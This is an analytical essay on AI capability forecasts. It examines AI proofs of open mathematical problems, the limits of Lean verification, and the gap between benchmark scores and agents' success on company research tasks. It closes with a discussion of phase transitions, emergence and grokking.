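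## What solving open mathematical problems shows

An unsolved mathematical problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. Solving one is therefore strong evidence against the claim that high scores come from recall. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, because mathematics is unusually easy for AI companies to train on and search through.

### Known answers and unknown ones

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, comes close to research, but the person who wrote each problem knows the answer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

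Epoch also has a set of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved only two within a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts.

Astra's score of 3% on the Erdős problems shows that a model can get nearly full marks on very hard questions with known answers and still fail at most open ones. The low score doesn't mean that Astra recalled its FrontierMath answers, because someone has to solve a FrontierMath problem before it can enter the benchmark, whereas an Erdős problem stays open only if everyone who tried it has failed.

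A problem can also seem open after it has been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions already in the literature, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. He withdrew the claim.

The first widely accepted success came on 20 May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine reports that the model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote in a commentary that no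 earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had asked him for the commentary.

OpenAI also claimed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026. According to the conjecture, every network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice, as the outlines of a cube's six faces use each of its edges.

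On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results from an early version of Astra, all on problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a post in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

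### What a proof checker guarantees

Each of the ten results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes a precise statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from logical axioms or from results already proved. Authors can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", but OpenAI's files contained no such gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

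Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was excruciatingly tedious until recently. Language models can now write them, which matters because the models' prose arguments often contain plausible errors. The kernel that checks the proofs is ordinary, rule-bound software that doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

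The main danger is that the Lean statement doesn't match the original problem. For example, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0 if an author declares both quantities to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a theorem about differences might be true in Lean for a reason unrelated to the original problem. An author could also assume something impossible, such as a number that is both even and odd, and then prove anything from it.

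| Question | Does a successful Lean check settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow from the last? | Yes, unless the checkers share a bug |
| Does the proof use extra axioms? | Lean can list them, but a person must read the list |
| Is the formal statement the famous problem? | No, an expert has to compare the two |
| Is the accompanying paper correct? | No, because Lean checks only the code |
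| Is the result new or important? | No |
| How much did people contribute? | No |

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found a flow that does reach infinite speed in a finite time.

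For a fluid of constant density, the equations can be arranged to give the outside force f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity. It is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force it needs, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The agents found a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. Some of the terms on the right become very large, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

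The Clay Institute's official description allows such a force in the versions of the problem that require a breakdown. OpenAI's result therefore met the terms of the problem, but it did not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

OpenAI's staff steered the work considerably. They began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which gave them reason to think the problems were within reach. They assigned different versions of the question to separate groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups.

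The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and OpenAI got its proof about 88 hours after launching the first agents. Solving the problem took about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already close to this result. They had used language models to prove that solutions to the equations without viscosity can break down when an outside force is applied. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they published it. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models, though it considers this unlikely. This possibility makes the Navier–Stokes result weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on recall. However, OpenAI's proofs differ significantly from theirs,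 and its result without viscosity needs no outside force.

Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In his blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, questioned whether the Lean check could be trusted but did not identify a specific fault. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their own.

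### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of breadth. The company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt and no further guidance. It published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

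The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) help determine how the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing higher up the complex plane. The model excluded them from a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would win an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

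It is still uncertain how much of the release is correct. The Economist counted only 127 papers with formal code and 10 with published reasoning, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) says that about 42% of the principal results have formal proofs. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 42% would be about 156 results if each family has one principal result. By either count, most of the release has no formal proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none with a Lean proof, and Woit says that some of the proofs are wrong.

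Experts have closely examined one of the main results. The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Khot conjectured that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

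Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof with Khot and other specialists. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, says in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that the main innovation is a new kind of code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy. It gets around the limits of the two codes used in earlier attempts. This is much stronger evidence of originality than a Lean file alone, because people who knew exactly where those attempts had failed could identify the new idea.

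### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the error is about 130, well below the square root of 1,000,000, which is 1,000.

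In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a full proof using a different approach, and that it also proved a more general version of the hypothesis.

They built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting. The method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. Detecting the repeats requires calculus, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers.

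In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the general approach and guided Claude to the setting where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the repeats. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result in the October release to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks and drew on mathematics done by another company's AI.

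Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable proof. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof its author didn't fully understand.

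The proof's logic has passed unusually thorough checks. Within a day, the non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers. In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had repeated the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other checks. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines.

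Mathematicians still have to understand the result, which is a slower process. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### From original proofs to general intelligence

These results are strong evidence that models do more than recombine memorised solutions. The October model worked on problems in number theory, geometry, graph colouring and the theory of computation, mostly without guidance. Some of its arguments are more than 100 pages long, and at least one contains an idea that specialists had missed for years.

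Forecasters hadn't expected this so soon. In July, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days earlier. People had long named this problem as a test of advanced AI, so enthusiasts didn't choose it afterwards. But an early success shows only that mathematical ability grew faster than expected, and other abilities may not have grown as much.

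Mathematical proofs can be checked automatically, which is the best reason to doubt that the success will extend to other fields. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a problem is correct and a company makes 10,000 attempts. Lean can pick out the ten correct ones automatically. A human judge who wrongly accepted just 1% of the failures would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the ten correct ones, so fewer than one accepted answer in ten would be correct. There may not be a judge even that accurate for business plans or public policies.

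This objection applies more to the Navier–Stokes result, which used 10,000 agents, than to the October release, which took three hours of work on one prompt and was not a vast search. However, the checker may have mattered earlier, during training, since a company can reward a model for correct proofs in a way that it can't for good policies. Smaller experiments give mixed results on whether that training also helps in other subjects.

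Mathematics also has a detailed written record, with papers that set out their arguments step by step. The agents working on Navier–Stokes could read a stored copy of the internet. Few managers or diplomats leave such a complete account of how they reached a decision. People were also pursuing promising approaches to both Millennium problems. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Conrad, his former supervisor, found the 900-page draft credible, though Masullo says it isn't ready for publication.

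In all these cases, people also supplied the question. A reader of Woit's blog divides mathematics into solving problems and building theories, and doubts that AI has yet done the second. The reader's example of a theory is Galois theory, which began with Évariste Galois studying which equations have solutions in a certain form and became a subject of its own. AI's new code for the Unique Games proof is an original tool, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to a comparable subject.

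The Riemann proof could provide better evidence on this point once people understand it. In March, Tao said that solving the problem would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If he was right, Claude and Alpöge must have found one or the other. But known methods may have been enough, and the difficulty may have been in combining more of them than one person could manage. That would still be impressive, but it would fit a system whose main advantages are persistence and wide reading.

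Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI. That would support the 2027 forecasts that depend on automated AI research, even if models remained poor at work where success is hard to check. His inference is plausible for tasks such as making training more efficient. It is weaker for choosing a research direction, because testing one can require a large training run, which can take months and be very expensive, while a proof checker responds in minutes or hours.

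Aaronson has shifted his views on AI further than most of his colleagues have. In November, a start-up announced that an internal Claude model had proved a conjecture he co-wrote in 2009. He hadn't yet understood the proof, but he accepted it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work.

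By late November, he was writing that the past week resembled how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, a period of runaway progress. He hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematical problems, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026). He also said he was virtually certain that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography, but he hadn't seen the details, so his claim gives others nothing to check. The Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that he now considers it possible, for the first time, that a solution to P versus NP is near. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every question whose answer they can quickly check.

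## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A proof checker can confirm that mathematics is correct, but most paid work has no equivalent. A manager might ask for a better sign-up page or a hiring plan, and colleagues may still disagree months later about whether the result was good. The best evidence on such work comes from inside the AI companies, where agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons suggest. The size of this gap depends heavily on how one measures a task. On the measure most favourable to the forecasters, the gap delays their predicted dates by less than a year.

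### Why benchmark tasks are tidier than work

To score a task automatically, a test-maker needs a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The instructions must cover everything the program will check, every attempt must start from the same files, and the work must have a definite end. "Make this function pass these twelve tests" meets those conditions, but "Find out why customers abandon the form" doesn't, because the answer may depend on a conversation with the sales team and nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance.

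Leaving out tasks that a machine can't check raises scores, even if the test-maker doesn't intend it. Suppose a machine can check 40 of a company's 100 tasks, and a model succeeds at 70% of those and 30% of the others. The model would score 70% on a benchmark made from the checkable tasks, but it would succeed at only 46% of all the company's tasks.

### How agents perform on OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gave the first detailed account of how often agents succeed at tasks set by an AI company's staff. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so even these figures over-represent work with checkable results.

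Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

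The rate also varied with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with others in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The communication, analysis and infrastructure rows are broad categories, measured from August to October, and the other rows are narrower.

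| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

At OpenAI, the order of the tasks AI does best is nearly the reverse of what ease of checking alone would predict. A program can test code more easily than it can judge a written summary, so code should come first. The comparison doesn't hold task length constant, and watching a training run may be easier than writing code for a complicated system. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a high score on programming benchmarks carries over to a company's own software.

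The records also contain little of the most loosely defined work. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output in OpenAI's September figures, and people still chose the research priorities.

### Naam's argument

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He published the essay in November 2026, just after OpenAI's second report.

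Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. A chart published with the original *AI 2027* scenario projected that models would by now complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year.

Naam then compares these with the companies' records, using an 80% success rate. Agents at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, reached that rate on tasks of about nine minutes. The figure at OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

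Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons gives estimates of roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure is too high by a factor of more than 100.

METR had expected some gap. Its task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who already knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam replies that the gaps he found are several times larger than that.

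A large gap needn't matter for long if both measures grow at the same rate. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. Naam therefore also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

Naam makes the more sceptical case from the industry's own records, which is also unusual for that side of the debate. Richard Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology tend to look at markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry.

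### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. The estimates below use the midpoint of each task group's time range on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and are fitted with the same S-shaped curve that METR uses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
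| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 80% standard, the October estimate and the slow growth both agree with Naam's. At the 50% standard, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with the 3.8-fold growth implied by METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The gap therefore roughly tripled at 80% but widened by only about half at 50%.

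The 80% estimate is also much less certain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's own estimate may be more certain, since OpenAI also has data on shorter tasks. But Google's chart covers only one period, so his claim that the gap is growing depends on four months of data from one company.

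Impossible requests are another reason to be wary of the 80% standard. If 15% of requests are impossible as the researcher wrote them, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could then stay short even while it improved greatly on long tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he reports that the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions much.

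### Replies to Naam

The strongest reply is that METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's hours. METR counts the hours a capable programmer who is new to the problem would need. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the code well, and if such researchers are ten times as fast, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about seven months.

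The same conversion changes when agents could do a month of work. With a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours that doubles every five months, OpenAI's agents would reach a full working month of 167 hours in about May 2029. But if a month of work on METR's scale takes an insider only 17 hours, they would reach that point around New Year 2028. The right conversion is probably between the two, and it affects the forecast far more than whether the raw gap is 33-fold or 41-fold.

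OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) suggests that researchers may have become better at picking suitable tasks, which would exaggerate the models' progress. They may also have become more ambitious, which would understate it. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of well-defined three-hour tasks and 20% of vague ones. If researchers go from delegating equal numbers of each to delegating three vague tasks for every well-defined one, the success rate falls from 40% to 30% with no change in the agents.

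Anthropic has published nothing comparable, although it has the best evidence of faster research. Its finding that Claude led 26% of its research work in August measures Claude's share of the work, not its success rate on tasks of a given length. Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The missing data can't support either side, but they mean his conclusion may not hold for the company that seems to be moving fastest.

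Mowshowitz stresses that tests of public models miss the more powerful models that companies haven't released. This is a fair objection, but it hardly applies to OpenAI's records, because OpenAI's researchers use its unreleased models. Their spending on agents rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the October results already reflect the use of a model that outsiders first used in September, and perhaps of newer ones.

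### Work that people judge

If machine scoring makes tests too tidy, people can judge the results instead. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. A model receives instructions and reference files and must produce finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet. Experts then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

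On the 220 tasks used at GDPval's launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December.

These rates are much higher than the 35% that OpenAI's agents achieved on four-to-eight-hour research tasks ten months later, even though neither set of tasks has an automatic check. The most likely reason is that the GDPval model gets every relevant file and a clear description of what the client wants, whereas a researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or an undocumented quirk in the code. Using human judges therefore removes only one of the ways in which benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

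A later variant by the testing company Artificial Analysis has models compete on the 220 tasks and gives each a rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis reported in *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1606 in February, nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2. A lead of that size means winning about 70% of direct comparisons. The ratings can keep rising after a model has overtaken most professionals, but they can't show how far it has overtaken them because they only compare models with other models.

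The Remote Labor Index is a harder benchmark, made up of 240 real freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good.

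The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index launched. Eight months later, The Decoder reports, Claude Fable 5 automated 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain came from a stronger harness, the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety used for the new tests.

The best agent failed to match a professional on five projects out of six, even though models were already beating professionals on most GDPval tasks. But the index has risen quickly. If it follows an S-shaped curve at the pace of those eight months, it will reach 50% about seven months after the Fable 5 result and 95% about twelve months later, around the end of 2027. Two data points are far too few to establish a trend, but the index does show that models are improving at work that no program can score.

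Research has even vaguer goals than freelance work. A good test would give agents the questions behind unpublished papers, so they couldn't have read the answers. Experts would then judge the agents' papers alongside papers by people, without knowing which were which. If the agents did all the engineering but the experts rejected their papers, the obstacle would be research judgment rather than programming skill.

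Such a test would need more than a few papers. If the experts would reject three out of four attempts by competent human researchers, they would reject two in a row 56% of the time, so we would learn little about the agents from two rejections.

Interviews with OpenAI's researchers provide some evidence about agents' research judgment. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Interviews are a weak measure of originality, but the change in pretraining is the kind one would expect if models were starting to acquire research judgment.

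### More activity, not always more output

If agents make programmers much more productive, companies should eventually release more software. But a large rise in coding may produce only a small rise in releases, just as AI research speeds up by less than its staff do.

Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. If only the coding becomes three times as fast, releases become about 1.3 times as frequent.

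Even a large rise in releases wouldn't prove that the extra software was valuable. A second good calendar application, for instance, may just take users from the first.

Activity is a poor guide to output inside AI companies too. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers had agents running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. By October, the agents averaged 5.7 working days per researcher per day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power than before.

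### Reliability over many steps

Errors accumulate in long work tasks, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives other cases.

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
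| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A benchmark of single steps would show a modest improvement from 95% to 99%, yet success on the 20-step task would more than double.

The calculation holds only if agents never recover from an error. If an agent notices and fixes half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, so the agent completes 60% of the 20-step tasks.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. If every hour of work carried the same risk, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. In October, the agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but they managed 35%. In March, they managed 13% on the longer tasks, compared with an implied 5%. Either the agents fix many of their mistakes, or some tasks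 are beyond them whatever the length and they can do others fairly reliably.

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. If an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, a researcher who spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand when the agent fails, needs 117 minutes on average instead of 180. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task by hand. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so the time saved is often less than it first appears.

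This helps reconcile Naam's 16 minutes with the value OpenAI's staff place on their agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the agents for three months. People may exaggerate when they answer hypothetical questions, but agents can clearly do useful work beyond their 80% horizon when an expert catches the failures. The horizon matters much more for a forecast in which AI replaces the expert.

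### Missing ability, low reliability or slow adoption

A gap between test scores and results at work can have three causes. The model may be unable to do some necessary part of the job. It may be able to do every part but make too many mistakes. Or it may do the job well enough, but people haven't yet learned to use it or reorganised their work around it. These causes are easy to confuse. If a model succeeds half the time on a company's tasks, it might always complete the same half and fail the rest, which suggests missing ability, or it might complete each task half the time, which suggests low reliability.

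| Test | If ability is missing | If reliability is low | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each failed task ten times | It fails nearly every time | It succeeds in some attempts | There are few failures to repeat |
| Have an expert correct one mistake | The agent soon gets stuck again | The agent usually finishes | The agent rarely needs the correction |
| Train a random half of staff to use agents | Output hardly changes | Output rises where checking is cheap | Output rises a lot |

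Slow adoption can't explain OpenAI's success rates or the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because both count only tasks that someone gave to an agent. Slow adoption may explain part of the weak effect on the wider economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) follows 12 indicators of economic transformation by AI, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. Those results predate the models released in the autumn, and many companies take longer than a few months to change how they work.

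Adoption is uneven even among people with easy access to agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Fortune (2026) describes a few people who are comfortable running many agents at once and a majority who use them more hesitantly. Some of the difference may come from their work, since a person who launches training runs has less to delegate than one who monitors them.

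Human interventions in OpenAI's longer tasks are consistent with low reliability if a brief correction was enough for the agent to finish, but they suggest the agent lacked the ability if the person had to supply the central idea. The clearest sign of missing ability is that OpenAI's researchers still criticise the agents' research judgment, as The Rundown AI reports, although this is their opinion, not a test result.

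Missing research judgment would be the most serious of these problems for the 2027 forecasts. Companies can reduce errors by running several attempts and checking them, and an AI company has a strong incentive to adopt its own agents quickly. But repeated attempts help little if none contains a good idea, or if only a human expert can recognise one. OpenAI could learn more by giving each new model the tasks its agents failed in March, with the original instructions and files. This would keep the mix of tasks constant, and ten attempts at each task would show whether the model still fails it sometimes or every time.

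## What would count as a phase transition

Some forecasts of AGI in 2027 assume that progress will change in kind. People often call such a change a phase transition, a term from physics. Heating water at sea level from 98 °C to 99 °C hardly changes its density, but just above 100 °C it turns to steam, which is about 1,600 times less dense. Temperature is the control variable, which the experimenter adjusts, and density is the measured variable.

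A phase transition can be sudden or gradual, but in both cases the material behaves differently on either side of a critical point. Iron's magnetism weakens smoothly as the metal gets hotter, and above about 770 °C the iron can't stay magnetised by itself. A steep graph doesn't show a phase transition unless behaviour also changes in this way.

People who describe AI progress as a phase transition rarely say what is changing abruptly or what is driving the change. They may mean that one ability appears suddenly as training increases, that the overall rate of progress has risen for good, or that AI now improves AI so strongly that progress will keep speeding up even if companies stop adding chips and staff. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

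### Sudden gains in one ability

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had about 13 billion parameters, and then its score rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most reported jumps in language models' abilities came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they instead counted how many digits were wrong in GPT-3's answers, performance improved gradually with model size. They also created an apparent jump in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

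If one wrong step is enough to fail a task, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lifts its success on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%, even though the model is only making fewer mistakes of the same sort. On longer tasks, the improvement takes longer to show. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last, starting from 20%. On a 200-step task, the first three models score almost zero, and the next four score about 1%, 8%, 29% and 53%. Someone who watched only that task would see years of failure and then what looked like a breakthrough, even though the error rate had fallen steadily.

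All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A customer who needs a working database can't use one if a few steps failed, so steady gains in accuracy could suddenly change what companies buy. That would matter to the economy, but it wouldn't mean models had begun to improve faster. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to attribute to scoring, because it seems to have come mainly from models understanding more of the games.

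### Grokking

Some abilities do appear late and abruptly. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported an example they called grokking. They trained small networks on half the entries of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In one run, the network learned nearly all the training entries within about 1,000 steps, but it did little better than chance on the others until about 100,000. It then began to learn the general rule, and eventually got nearly every entry right.

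Grokking is closer to a phase transition in the physical sense, because the network changes how it solves the problem, from memorising answers to using a general method. But this change is less sudden than it looks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of such a network and found that the general method had developed gradually before the test score rose, and that the network then discarded its memorised answers.

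In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning training. They chose families of programming problems that a model couldn't solve even after many attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to reward on such problems, so they first gave credit for partly correct programs. After a long period of almost no full successes, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The new skill carried over to similar problems and to new combinations of familiar steps, but much less to problems that required a different approach.

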